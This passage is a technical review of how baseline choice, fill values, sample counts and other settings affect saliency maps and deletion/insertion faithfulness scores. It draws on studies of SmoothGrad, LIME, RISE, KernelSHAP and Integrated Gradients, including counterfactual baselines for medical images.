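at the input (1, 1, 1) with a zero fill. Hiding either of the first two inputs alone changes nothing, because the other one takes over. One-at-a-time occlusion with a zero baseline therefore gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.4. Following that order produces outputs of 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. Hiding the first two inputs before the third gives 1.4, 0.4 and 0, or 1.8 in total, which is better even though occlusion used exactly the same replacement as the test.

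Value Zeroing is a method for language models that sets a word's features to zero and measures the effect. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that it should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that record changes in predicted probability, because it measures the same thing. With interactions like the one above, Value Zeroing has a strong advantage on these tests but is not a strict upper bound. The paper's own test records whether the predicted class flips, which its authors expect to weaken the advantage.

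In practice the advantage can be large. Covert and colleagues explained a digit classifier's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is, on 100 handwritten digits. They compared ways of removing pixels both in the explanation method and in the test. One way was to set pixels to zero. Another was to use a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the classifier's output from partly hidden images. Since hiding useful pixels should increase the loss, a higher deletion score is better here. For explanations based on Shapley values, the averaging rule behind SHAP, they found:

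| How the explanation removes pixels | Deletion score, test uses zeros | Deletion score, test uses the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.286 | 0.466 |
| Surrogate | 4.443 | 3.151 |

Each explanation wins by a wide margin when the test removes pixels the same way the explanation does. Neither column shows which map is more faithful, and a researcher who ran only one of the tests would not have known this.

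Matching the baseline to the fill also hides mistakes. If a pixel already has the fill colour, masking it doesn't change the image, so a method with the same baseline gives it a score of zero and the test never penalises the omission. Covert and colleagues give the example of the empty space at the top of a handwritten 4, which distinguishes the digit from a 9. The space is black, so explanations that replace pixels with black always give it a score of zero, and a deletion test with a black fill can't show that the classifier relied on it.

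## Experiments that change one setting at a time

Theory gives the rate at which sampling error shrinks, but we need experiments to measure how far a setting moves a real network's scores. The simplest design changes one setting, keeps the others at their defaults, and records how the map and its score on masked images change. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) reports the first systematic study of this kind.

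They drew 1,735 ImageNet photographs at random from those that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. Two of the classifiers were the ordinary GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two had the same architectures but were adversarially robust, meaning they had trained on adversarial examples and learned to ignore the alterations in them. Robustness reduces accuracy. The robust ResNet-50 labels 56 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 76 per cent for the ordinary one.

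| Method | Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Number of noisy copies | 50, 100, 200, 500, 800 |
| SmoothGrad | Noise level | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Iterations | 10, 150, 300, 450 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Blur radius | 5, 10, 30 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Random seed | 0 to 4 |
| Sliding patch | Patch side, wide range | 5, 17, 29, 41, 53 |
| Sliding patch | Patch side, narrow range | 52, 53, 54 |
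| LIME | Random seed | 0 to 4 |
| LIME | Number of samples | 500, 1,000 |
| LIME | Number of superpixels | 50 and 150 are the only values mentioned |

Bansal and colleagues compared each new map with a reference map by the rank order of the pixels, the directions of the edges, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. They also scored each map's accuracy using localization error, a deletion score and an insertion score. Localization error measures how badly a map misses the main object as outlined by people, so it tests agreement with people. According to the paper, the deletion and insertion scores both use a zero fill.

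### How the maps changed

The effect of patch size had the clearest explanation. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black 224×224 image, once at 19×19 pixels and once at 84×84, and ran the sliding patch over each image at all five sizes in the wide range. For the large ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because covering a small part of the ball hardly changed the score. For the small ball, the marked region grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball.

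The marked region grows with the patch because a patch of side $p$ overlaps an object of side $s$ in up to $p+s-1$ positions along each axis, so the region can be that many pixels wide. For the small ball, this limit is 23 pixels with the smallest patch and 71 with the largest. No single patch size suits both balls, and a user doesn't know in advance how large the relevant object is. In a photograph of a white fence that filled much of the frame, even the 53-pixel patch barely lowered the score.

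A second effect of patch size may be a software artifact. The supplement to *SAM* describes a patch that stays inside the frame and moves 3 pixels at a time. A 53-pixel patch then has 58 positions along each side, which span the middle 174 pixels of the image. The program enlarges this grid to the full 224 pixels, a factor of 1.29. If the code works as described, an object centred 60 pixels from the middle of the photograph appears about 77 pixels from the middle of the map. With a 5-pixel patch, the factor is only 1.01. Some of the measured effect of patch size on deletion scores could therefore come from this shift in the maps.

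The SmoothGrad paper reports that maps, judged by eye, change little above 50 copies. Maps made with 100 to 800 copies had an average SSIM with the 50-copy map of 0.79 on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.64 on GoogLeNet. The maps may look alike to a person, but they differ pixel by pixel. These differences can matter in a deletion test, which removes pixels in the order the map ranks them.

Changing the noise level also altered the maps substantially. In one example, ResNet-50's map became noisier as the noise level rose from 0.1 to 0.3, while the robust network's map became smoother. In theory, more noise makes the map smoother, but only with an unlimited number of copies. With a fixed number, stronger noise can also make the individual gradients vary more, which leaves more sampling error in the average. Sarpong and Commey describe the noise level as a trade-off between locality and stability,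 so raising it to steady the map also changes what the map measures.

Meaningful Perturbation searches for its mask step by step, and the search doesn't always converge. On a photograph of a studio couch, ResNet-50's mask looked stable at iterations 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at 289, 309, 319 and 449. The default is to stop at iteration 300. For the robust network, the search converged after about 10 iterations. The random seed also affects the result if the search starts from a random mask, as it often does in practice. The original method starts from a circular mask, which suits ImageNet's centred objects and already suppresses 99 per cent of the class score.

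Changing only the seed altered LIME's maps, with an average SSIM of only 0.56 on ResNet-50. The measure based on edge directions still stayed high, because every run used the same superpixels and the maps therefore had the same outlines. Reporting only that measure would have made LIME appear stable.

### The spread of scores on a single image

Bansal and colleagues also measured how much these changes in the maps moved the scores. In their first analysis, they took one image, scored its map at every value of a setting, and computed the standard deviation of those scores. They then averaged the standard deviations over all images. The supplement to *SAM* gives the results. For the ResNet-50 pair, each entry below is the mean score followed by this average spread:

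| Setting varied | Insertion, ordinary | Insertion, robust | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad copies | 0.201 ± 0.039 | 0.275 ± 0.009 | 0.234 ± 0.045 | 0.305 ± 0.010 |
| Patch side, 52 to 54 | 0.596 ± 0.023 | 0.470 ± 0.008 | 0.258 ± 0.017 | 0.146 ± 0.004 |
| Patch side, 5 to 53 | 0.485 ± 0.149 | 0.449 ± 0.086 | 0.234 ± 0.089 | 0.148 ± 0.053 |
| LIME seed | 0.722 ± 0.042 | 0.455 ± 0.042 | 0.180 ± 0.028 | 0.144 ± 0.022 |
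| Meaningful Perturbation seed | 0.618 ± 0.056 | 0.433 ± 0.023 | 0.206 ± 0.052 | 0.141 ± 0.012 |

These spreads are large for a single image. In the comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues, the best and worst of four methods differed by 0.035 in average deletion score on ResNet-50. Changing only the seed of Meaningful Perturbation typically changes one image's deletion score by more than that. If two methods are compared on one image with one seed each, the difference in their scores may therefore come from the seeds.

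SmoothGrad would have scored better on both tests with its pixel ranking reversed. With the same fill, reversing a map swaps its deletion and insertion scores, and SmoothGrad's deletion score (0.234) is higher than its insertion score (0.201). The same is true for all four classifiers. This is probably because the paper averages signed gradients. A positive gradient means that brightening the pixel would raise the class score, but not necessarily that hiding the pixel would lower it. The SmoothGrad row therefore measures how much a poor score varies, and may be weak evidence about the version that averages absolute values.

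Localization error was far more sensitive than either masking score. Changing the patch by a single pixel gave a spread of 0.09 on GoogLeNet and 0.12 on ResNet-50. That is about a quarter of the mean error according to the paper's table, although the paper's text gives about 10 per cent. Averaged over all the settings in the table, the spread was about half the mean for ordinary classifiers and a third for robust ones.

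### Why the average over a dataset behaves differently

Most papers report one average score over a whole dataset, and the second analysis by Bansal and colleagues measured how much that average varies as one setting changes. For each value of the setting, they averaged the scores of all 1,735 images. They then took the standard deviation of these averages and averaged it over the four classifiers.

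The two analyses can give opposite impressions of the same setting. Write the score of image $j$ at setting value $h$ as

$$A_j(h)=a_j+c(h)+e_j(h)$$

where $a_j$ is the image's usual score, $c(h)$ is a shift common to all images, and $e_j(h)$ is a shift that belongs to that image alone. If the individual shifts are independent and have equal variance, then over $n$ images

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\bar A(h)\big)=\mathrm{Var}\big(c(h)\big)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(e_j(h)\big)}{n}$$

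Averaging over 1,735 images makes random variation between images about 42 times smaller (the square root of 1,735), but it does not reduce a change shared by every image. A new LIME seed raises some scores and lowers others at random, so its spread of 0.042 on a single image should shrink to about 0.001 in the dataset average. A setting that lowers every image's score by 0.042 lowers the average by 0.042, however many images the study uses.

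Some settings have large, systematic effects on individual photographs. A larger patch may improve the map of a large object and worsen the map of a small one. If these effects cancel over the dataset, average faithfulness barely changes, even though the setting matters for nearly every photograph. A steady average therefore can't show that a setting is harmless for someone explaining a single prediction.

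### What the ratio of 130.5 means

In LIME, the number of superpixels changed the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as the seed did. In Meaningful Perturbation, the number of iterations changed it 74 times as much as the seed did, and the blur radius 16.6 times as much. These ratios are large mainly because averaging almost removes the seed's effect.

If the seed affects each image independently, dividing by 42 puts the effects back on the scale of one image. Changing the number of superpixels then shifts the average by about three times as much as a new seed typically shifts a single image. The figure is about 1.8 for the iterations of Meaningful Perturbation and about 0.4 for the blur radius. Independence is less certain for Meaningful Perturbation. If the program resets the seed for each image, all 1,735 searches start from the same random mask, and a mask that happens to cover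 the centre could affect many images in the same way.

The ratio also depends on how many images the study used. With 100 images, the seed's effect on the average would be about four times larger, and the ratio for superpixels would fall to about 31. With 10,000 images, the ratio would rise to about 313. Its decimal place is not meaningful, because each standard deviation for the seed comes from only five runs. Even the average of these standard deviations over four classifiers has an uncertainty of nearly 20 per cent, enough to move the ratio to 110 or 160.

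The range of values tested matters just as much. Varying the sliding patch from 5 to 53 pixels gave a spread in ResNet-50's insertion scores 6.6 times as large as varying it from 52 to 54 pixels. A single extreme value can produce most of a spread. The study varied the number of iterations from 10 to 450, and after 10 the search has made little progress on an ordinary network. Suppose the average insertion scores were 0.30 after 10 iterations and 0.55, 0.56 and 0.56 after 150, 300 and 450. Their standard deviation is 0.111, but it falls to 0.005 without the first value. A reader would conclude from the first figure that the number of iterations is critical and from the second that it hardly matters.

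Random seeds have no range comparable to a hyperparameter's, because no seed is more extreme than another. The ratio of a hyperparameter's effect to a seed's effect depends on the range of values chosen for the hyperparameter. A fair comparison of settings requires ranges that careful users might pick, such as the values in published papers.

### When robust classifiers give steadier scores

Across the settings in their per-image analysis, Bansal and colleagues found that accuracy scores varied 2.4 times as much for ordinary classifiers as for robust ones. The difference was largest for methods that use gradients. Changing SmoothGrad's number of noisy copies moved deletion scores nearly five times as much on the ordinary ResNet-50 as on the robust one, and changing Meaningful Perturbation's seed moved them more than four times as much. Adding small noise to an image hardly changes a robust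 network's gradient, so different noisy copies give similar gradients.

LIME is the main exception. On ResNet-50, its insertion scores had a spread of 0.042 for both the ordinary and the robust classifier. Because the robust network's scores are lower overall, that spread is 9 per cent of its mean, against 6 per cent for the ordinary network. Large changes in patch size are a partial exception. The scores varied less for the robust ResNet-50, but its maps varied more, with an average SSIM of 0.69 against 0.82 for the ordinary one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that robust networks learned to ignore small changes to single pixels, while LIME and the sliding patch cover whole regions.

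A robust classifier can't be used to explain the ordinary one, because it is a different model that may use different evidence. In the study, raising the number of SmoothGrad copies from 0 to 800 made the ordinary ResNet-50's map look more like the robust model's plain gradient map, although the ordinary network had not changed. SSIM between the maps rose by up to 1.4 times on average. Smooth maps tend to resemble each other whatever they show, so a cleaner map is weak evidence of a more faithful one.

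### Three independent runs of RISE

Brunke, Agrawal and George tested RISE, which Bansal and colleagues did not, on ResNet-50 in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*. They used the standard 7×7 grid and keep probability of 0.5, but 32,768 masks, four times the usual number. For each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, they made three maps from independent sets of masks and measured the Euclidean distance between each pair of maps. They called an image converged if all three distances were below 2,000, and only 389 images met this criterion.

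This number is hard to interpret because of how they chose the threshold. They set it at 2,000, the peak of the histogram of distances for 1,000 images, and then checked by eye that it gave sensible results. A threshold at the most common distance will fail a large share of images however small the distances are. With four times as many masks, every distance should roughly halve and the peak should move to about 1,000. A threshold set at the new peak would again pass about 390 images, even though every map had improved.

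The scale of the distances is also unclear. RISE scores lie between 0 and about 1, so the distance between two maps of 50,176 pixels can't be much more than 224. A distance of 2,000 is possible only if the program first rescaled the maps, and the paper doesn't explain how it did this. If it stretched each map's values to fill the same range, it magnified the noise in maps with little contrast. The distance between pixel values also doesn't directly measure how differently two maps rank the pixels, and the deletion score depends on that ranking.

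One photograph with several goldfish never came near the threshold at a keep probability of 0.5 but passed it at 0.1. Brunke and colleagues suggest that when a mask leaves half the image visible, at least one fish almost always shows, so the score is high whichever fish the mask hides.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the photograph contains five fish in separate regions, any one of which gives a score of 1. With keep probability $p$, a mask hides all five with probability $(1-p)^5$. The true RISE score of a fish therefore exceeds that of the background by

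$$1-\big(1-(1-p)^5\big)=(1-p)^5$$

This is 0.03 at $p=0.5$ and 0.59 at $p=0.1$. With the noise included, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 7,900 masks at $p=0.5$, but after only about 135 at $p=0.1$. The real photograph required nearly all of its 32,768 masks even at $p=0.1$, probably because ResNet-50 gives less confident predictions than this imaginary classifier when the input shows a single fish or part of one.

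Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues (2022) met the same difficulty in *BOREx* with a method that hides one square at a time. Hiding one goldfish hardly changes the score while others remain visible, so their map was nearly the same everywhere. They solved this by also showing the classifier each square with everything else hidden and taking the difference between the two scores.

Lowering the keep probability speeds up convergence, but it also changes what the map measures, from how much each region matters when half the picture is visible to how much it matters when almost nothing else is. Grid size also affects what the map measures. When Brunke and colleagues refined the grid from 3×3 to 7×7, the maps separated individual dogs more clearly. The distance between runs grew for one photograph and shrank for another, so no simple rule links grid size to convergence.

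### Reversals when the baseline or fill changes

Brunke and colleagues then changed the baseline inside RISE, using only images whose maps had converged at 16,384 masks. They tried black, grey, white, the mean colour and a strong blur. In one photograph of people, the number of people highlighted depended on the baseline. In a photograph of a bird, the map marked the left wing with one baseline and the feet with another. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these differences, since independent runs with the same baseline agreed.

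A separate experiment kept the maps fixed and changed only the fill in the test. It compared a RISE map with a Grad-CAM map by hiding one pixel at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. On a photograph of a flamingo, RISE scored better with a blurred fill, but Grad-CAM scored better when the fill was the mean colour. Grad-CAM also scored better with the blurred fill when the lowest-ranked pixels were hidden first.

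RISE had used the mean colour as its baseline, so it lost with the fill that matched its own baseline. A matching fill is certain to help with a linear classifier, but not on every image in a real network. Brunke and colleagues also note that the RISE map scored better with the blurred fill than with the matching one. That comparison is weaker, because a new fill changes the curve of every map. A better test is whether RISE gains or loses against another method under the same fill.

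The paper shows on chosen photographs that the fill can decide which method scores best on an image, but it does not count how often these reversals happen. Its conclusion that current methods of this kind should not be used in practice goes further than these examples can support.

### How RISE's scores improve with more masks

Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, measured what the convergence study left out: how the deletion and insertion scores themselves depend on the number of masks. The experiment used 200 random ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50. Of these, 142 showed one object of the class and 58 showed several. Sakowicz ran RISE seven times at each of eight configurations, with four grid sizes and two keep probabilities, and saved the maps along the way. The averages over all eight were:

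| Masks | Deletion, one object | Deletion, several | Insertion, one object | Insertion, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1250 | 0.1621 | 0.6158 | 0.5165 |
| 250 | 0.1108 | 0.1489 | 0.6393 | 0.5439 |
| 500 | 0.1051 | 0.1427 | 0.6509 | 0.5600 |
| 1,000 | 0.0976 | 0.1365 | 0.6611 | 0.5711 |
| 4,000 | 0.0910 | 0.1321 | 0.6704 | 0.5800 |

Increasing the number of masks, $N$, improved every score, but the penalty from noise fell more like $1/\sqrt N$ than the faster $1/N$ rate expected for a classifier that adds up its pixels. For insertion with one object, dividing each gain by the change in $1/\sqrt N$ gives values close to constant (0.64, 0.63, 0.78 and 0.59), while dividing by the change in $1/N$ gives values that rise from about 4 to 12.

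If the $1/\sqrt N$ pattern continues, using unlimited masks instead of 4,000 would lower the one-object deletion score by about 0.006 and raise insertion by about 0.010. These estimates are extrapolated from 200 images, but the estimated drop in deletion is larger than RISE's published lead of 0.0034 over LIME on VGG-16, which was also measured with 4,000 masks.

In the same experiment, maps of one-object photographs from independent runs with 4,000 masks had an average SSIM of 0.9988. By this measure, RISE had converged almost perfectly with an eighth of the masks that Brunke and colleagues used, which is a very different conclusion from the one suggested by the count of 389 images in 1,000.

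Even so, the deletion score of a one-object image varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0126, or 14 per cent of the average score. Increasing the number of masks from 100 to 4,000 had reduced the maps' shortfall from perfect SSIM by a factor of 36, but the spread in deletion scores by only a factor of 3. Small errors in a map can change the order of many pixels with similar values, and a few changes early in that order can matter if the classifier's score drops steeply. A user who wants a reliable deletion score for one image should therefore measure it over several runs and not rely on the maps looking alike.

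The other settings had effects of similar size. With 4,000 masks, RISE's averages over all 200 photographs were:

| Grid | Deletion, keep 0.25 | Deletion, keep 0.5 | Insertion, keep 0.25 | Insertion, keep 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.1120 | 0.1257 | 0.6295 | 0.6284 |
| 5×5 | 0.1006 | 0.1101 | 0.6405 | 0.6427 |
| 7×7 | 0.0939 | 0.0985 | 0.6476 | 0.6575 |
| 9×9 | 0.0898 | 0.0928 | 0.6464 | 0.6611 |

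At a keep probability of 0.5, moving from the coarsest grid to the finest lowered the deletion score by 0.033, about as much as increasing the number of masks from 100 to 4,000 did for one-object images. The lower keep probability gave better deletion scores on every grid but worse insertion scores on all except the coarsest. The best keep probability for RISE therefore generally depends on which test the researcher runs.

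The stability of the maps is a poor guide to the best keep probability. In a wider search on two photographs, Sakowicz found that maps converged faster at higher keep probabilities but scored worse. At a keep probability of 1, every mask shows the whole image, so the map is identical in every run and contains no information. Very low values produce masks that hide the entire image and reveal nothing about where the evidence is. With a 4×4 grid and a keep probability of 0.125, this happens in more than one mask in ten. The 200-photograph experiment used a version of RISE that excludes such masks.

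### Why two reports of RISE's spread differ 29-fold

Sakowicz also repeated the original RISE experiment on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with the original settings and three runs. The deletion score on ResNet-50 was 0.0988 ± 0.0145. Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 0.1076 ± 0.0005, a spread 29 times smaller. Sakowicz could not find the cause, but the two spreads probably measure different things. The larger one appears to be the average spread on a single image, and the smaller one is the spread of the dataset average.

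Averaging more than accounts for the difference. Averaging 50,000 independent errors of 0.0145 should leave only about 0.00007, well below the 0.0005 in the original paper. The published figure may be larger because a run uses the same masks for every image. If those masks happened to show the centre too rarely, they would affect many photographs in the same way, and averaging would not remove the shared error.

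Sakowicz's average insertion score for RISE was 0.6582, against 0.7267 in the original paper. The gap remained after checks had ruled out the analysis code, the logic of the test and the reduced numerical precision as causes. With the lower score, RISE would fall below the published scores of LIME, Grad-CAM and the sliding patch, all of which it beats in the original table. Combining scores from two laboratories in one table can therefore change the ranking even when both report the same settings.

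### Sample counts for LIME and KernelSHAP

Recent measurements for LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores with a regression like LIME's, agree on which way adding samples changes the results, but not on how many samples are enough. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that KernelSHAP's error shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. The number a user needs depends on the model, the number of features and what the user wants to keep stable.

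*MorphoSHAP* (2026), which explains image classifiers, ran KernelSHAP with between 32 and 4,096 samples. The insertion and deletion scores levelled off after 1,024 samples, while the running time kept growing. Kikuchi and colleagues, whose method refines an existing map, got better insertion scores when starting from a RISE map made with 300 masks than when starting without a map, but they found no significant gain from using more than 300 masks. Both results concern scores over many images, so they can't show that each image's score had levelled off.

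Rankings take longer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared rankings at smaller sample counts with each method's own ranking at 1,024, using ten text inputs. On one of its two models, the average rank correlations were:

| Samples | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.621 | 0.668 |
| 256 | 0.730 | 0.794 |
| 512 | 0.793 | 0.842 |

The ranking at 1,024 samples is also noisy, so these numbers don't measure agreement with the true ranking. If the noise variance falls as $1/N$ and the runs are independent, the LIME figures imply that two runs with 1,024 samples would correlate at only about 0.8 to 0.9. Ten inputs are also too few to distinguish methods whose correlations differ by 0.05.

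*Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs, keeping the superpixels the same but drawing new random samples each time. It measured how well the runs agreed on the order of the ten most important superpixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard LIME scored 0.889, and two variants that fill hidden superpixels with plausible image content scored 0.852 and 0.723. These scores correspond to average rank correlations of 0.88, 0.84 and 0.69 between pairs of runs, the measure that *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses to define consistency. A sample count that works with one baseline (the content that replaces hidden superpixels) may therefore be too low with another.

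LIME can need far more samples for long inputs. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applied it to pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens, or word pieces. With the default of 5,000 samples, explanations of the same report changed from run to run. After repeated runs on hundreds of reports, the researchers chose about 50,000 samples, which they judged close to the minimum for repeatable results. This increased the time for each report from seconds to minutes.

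## Experiments on the baseline inside an explanation method

Drawing more samples makes a map more repeatable but doesn't help a user choose a baseline. An image classifier needs a number at every pixel, and it is hard to find one that means "no information here". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a health model that takes blood sugar as an input. Zero would not be a neutral baseline for this model, because a blood sugar level of zero is fatal.

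### Why a black baseline ignores black pixels

In Integrated Gradients, a pixel that already has the baseline's value scores zero, however steep the gradient, because the difference term $x_i-x'_i$ is zero. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale therefore score zero for the label "killer whale". Sundararajan and colleagues intended this behaviour, since a missing feature shouldn't count as important. But black can also be evidence, like the empty space at the top of a handwritten 4.

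Take a classifier for which darkness at the first pixel and brightness at the second are both evidence:

$$f(x)=1-x_1+0.5\,x_2$$

At the input (0, 0.8) the output is 1.4. Three baselines give these scores:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score, pixel 1 | Score, pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| White (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Farthest valid value (1, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

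Every row satisfies completeness, even though the attribution with the black baseline leaves out the stronger piece of evidence. With a white baseline, the attribution leaves out white pixels in the same way.

Sturmfels and colleagues altered a set of handwritten digits by setting the brightness of a patch in the top left corner of each image to $255\times y/9$, where $y$ is the digit. Their network got over 99 per cent of digits right, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. For the digit 0 the formula makes the patch black, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline must give it a score of zero. Baselines drawn from other training images avoid this problem because most of those images have a brighter corner.

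### Averaging over many baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared six baselines, each with a different drawback:

| Baseline | What replaces each pixel | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Zero | Gives black pixels no credit |
| Maximum distance | Black or white, whichever is farther from the pixel | Still contains much of the image |
| Blurred | A weighted average of the pixel and its neighbours | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
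| Uniform | A random value from the valid range | Gives little credit where the draw happens to match the pixel |
| Gaussian | The pixel plus random noise, clipped to the valid range | The same |
| Training set | The same pixel in another training image | Needs many draws |

A single random baseline leaves accidental gaps in the map, and averaging over many baselines fills them. Expected gradients, a method that Sturmfels and colleagues credit to Erion and colleagues, does this by drawing a baseline $x'$ from a reference set $D$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the path each time:

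$$EG_i(x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The user no longer picks one baseline but has to pick the reference data and the number of draws. For a linear classifier, the reference data matter only through their average:

$$EG_i=w_i\big(x_i-\mathbb E_D[x'_i]\big)$$

This Integrated Gradients map uses the average reference image as its baseline, so pixels of exactly average colour get zero attribution. With a black baseline, black pixels would get zero attribution instead.

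In a nonlinear model, averaging the maps from several baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. Suppose $f(x)=1-2|x-0.5|$, a detector that responds most strongly to mid-grey, and the input is 0.5. With a mid-grey baseline, the score is 0. With black and white baselines, each path gives a score of 1, so the average score is 1, even though the average of the two baselines is mid-grey.

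The number of draws matters even for a linear classifier, where Integrated Gradients is exact after one step. If a pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25 across the reference images, averaging over 50 draws gives its attribution a typical error of $0.25/\sqrt{50}\approx0.035$ times the pixel's weight. With 500 draws, the error falls to 0.011 times the weight. Sturmfels and colleagues also observed that expected gradients converged more slowly than Integrated Gradients with the same number of samples.

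Gaussian noise centred on the image is an odd reference distribution. Without clipping, the average difference between image and baseline is zero, so every attribution score for a linear classifier averages to zero and the map contains only sampling noise. For the same classifier, a version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each noisy gradient by the noisy image averages to $w_ix_i$, the correct ranking for a test with a zero fill. The close resemblance that Sturmfels and colleagues point out between the two methods is therefore misleading for a linear classifier.

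### How the six baselines scored on masked images

Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4, a convolutional network, had classified correctly. They replaced increasing numbers of the highest-ranked pixels with either the mean or pixels from a blurred copy of the photograph, and plotted the class's raw score as a fraction of its original value. A random ranking served as a control.

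The training-set and uniform baselines produced faster drops than most of the others, and the blurred baseline did equally well when the fill was also a blur. The blur result is expected, because matching the baseline to the fill gives the best possible score for a linear classifier. This may also partly explain why the other two did well under the mean fill, since uniform noise averages to mid-grey and training images average to something similar. It can't be the full explanation, because both also did well with the blurred fill.

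A second test found the centre of mass of each map and hid a growing square around that point, ignoring the order of individual pixels. All the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than random noise. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the middle, and the centre of mass of a random map is also near the middle, so the test had little power to separate good maps from bad ones.

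Sturmfels and colleagues declined to name a best baseline. They used 500 samples for every method, although baselines drawn from a distribution need more samples than constant ones. They also tried only one blur width, one noise level and two ways of filling masked pixels. They asked whether the uniform baseline would do even better if the test filled pixels with uniform noise, but left that experiment to others.

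More fundamentally, they question whether a classifier's output on a half-hidden photograph is informative at all. They add that this objection also applies to explanation methods such as Integrated Gradients, because the blends of baseline and photograph along the path are not natural images either.

### Healthy versions of medical images as baselines

Some researchers define the baseline by the classifier's output instead of by removing information from the image. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier's output does not favor one class over another. Their method, which they tested on synthetic data, searches for points on the boundary and picks one for each input. For a photograph, such a point could be an adversarial example almost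 identical to the original, which would be neutral for the classifier but still contain most of the image's information.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, use a baseline that lies past the classifier's decision boundary. It is a counterfactual, a synthetic version of a patient's image that looks healthy. One of their two generators is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They adjust the code until the classifier is 99 per cent confident that the rebuilt image is normal. The other is a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering towards the healthy class.

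The difference term that hides black pixels is useful here. Wherever the healthy version equals the original, the score is zero, so a perfect counterfactual would remove all the healthy tissue from the map. Geiger and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect ones. If $x^*$ is the perfect counterfactual and $b$ any other baseline,

$$\lVert IG(x;b)-IG(x;x^*)\rVert_2\le C\,\lVert b-x^*\rVert_2$$

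where $C$ depends on how steep the classifier's gradients are and how fast they change. A closer baseline has a lower ceiling on its error, but the bound does not guarantee that its actual error is lower.

The experiments used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, trained separately on each of three data sets. The first contains pressure maps of the oesophagus during swallowing (manometry), where several disorders show up as weak or absent pressure. The second contains chest X-rays, some with a pneumothorax, which is air around a collapsed lung and can appear as a dark region. The third contains brain scans, where tumours are mostly bright. The evaluation used 80, 263 and 277 images from these sets, respectively. All were correctly classified images of patients with the disease, and each had an outline of the diseased region.

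An earlier version of the paper gives the following ROC-AUC scores. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random pixel inside the outline ranks above a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect:

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Uniform noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
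| Expected gradients, 50 training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| One counterfactual | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Expected gradients, 50 counterfactuals | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

These results largely fit the blind spot. Counterfactuals helped most on manometry, where missing pressure is the symptom. On brain scans, where tumours are bright, a baseline of zeros did nearly as well as the best method. On chest X-rays, where the disease can be dark, a baseline of ones came first, but only by 0.01. Geiger and colleagues also report that their generator often failed to produce realistic healthy X-rays.

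Expected gradients with ordinary training images did better than a zero baseline on the manometry dataset but worse on the other two, so averaging is not a safe default. In the paper's revised version, even an average over 50 images from healthy patients scored consistently below the counterfactual baselines.

These scores measure agreement with a medical outline, and some of that agreement comes from the generator. Geiger and colleagues report that their generators changed pixels inside the outline 1.7 to 5.4 times as much as pixels outside it, and Integrated Gradients can assign importance only to pixels that changed. The gradients also contribute to the agreement, since using the raw difference between the image and its healthy version as the map gave worse scores in almost every comparison.

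### When the annotated region fails the deletion test

The earlier version of the paper reports that counterfactual baselines consistently produced some of the lowest curves when the test hid a growing square, and counts this as evidence of strong performance. But the November 2026 revision says masked-input tests are not a meaningful measure of quality in this setting.

Geiger and colleagues ran a control experiment that explains the change. They took the map made with the zero baseline and set every score outside the medical outline of the diseased region to zero. Because this map marks nothing outside that region, they expected hiding its top pixels to lower the classifier's confidence quickly. However, its confidence curve was not consistently among the lowest, particularly when the test hid individual pixels. The results also depended on whether the test filled hidden pixels with the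 image's mean, the midpoint of its darkest and brightest values, or the average healthy image.

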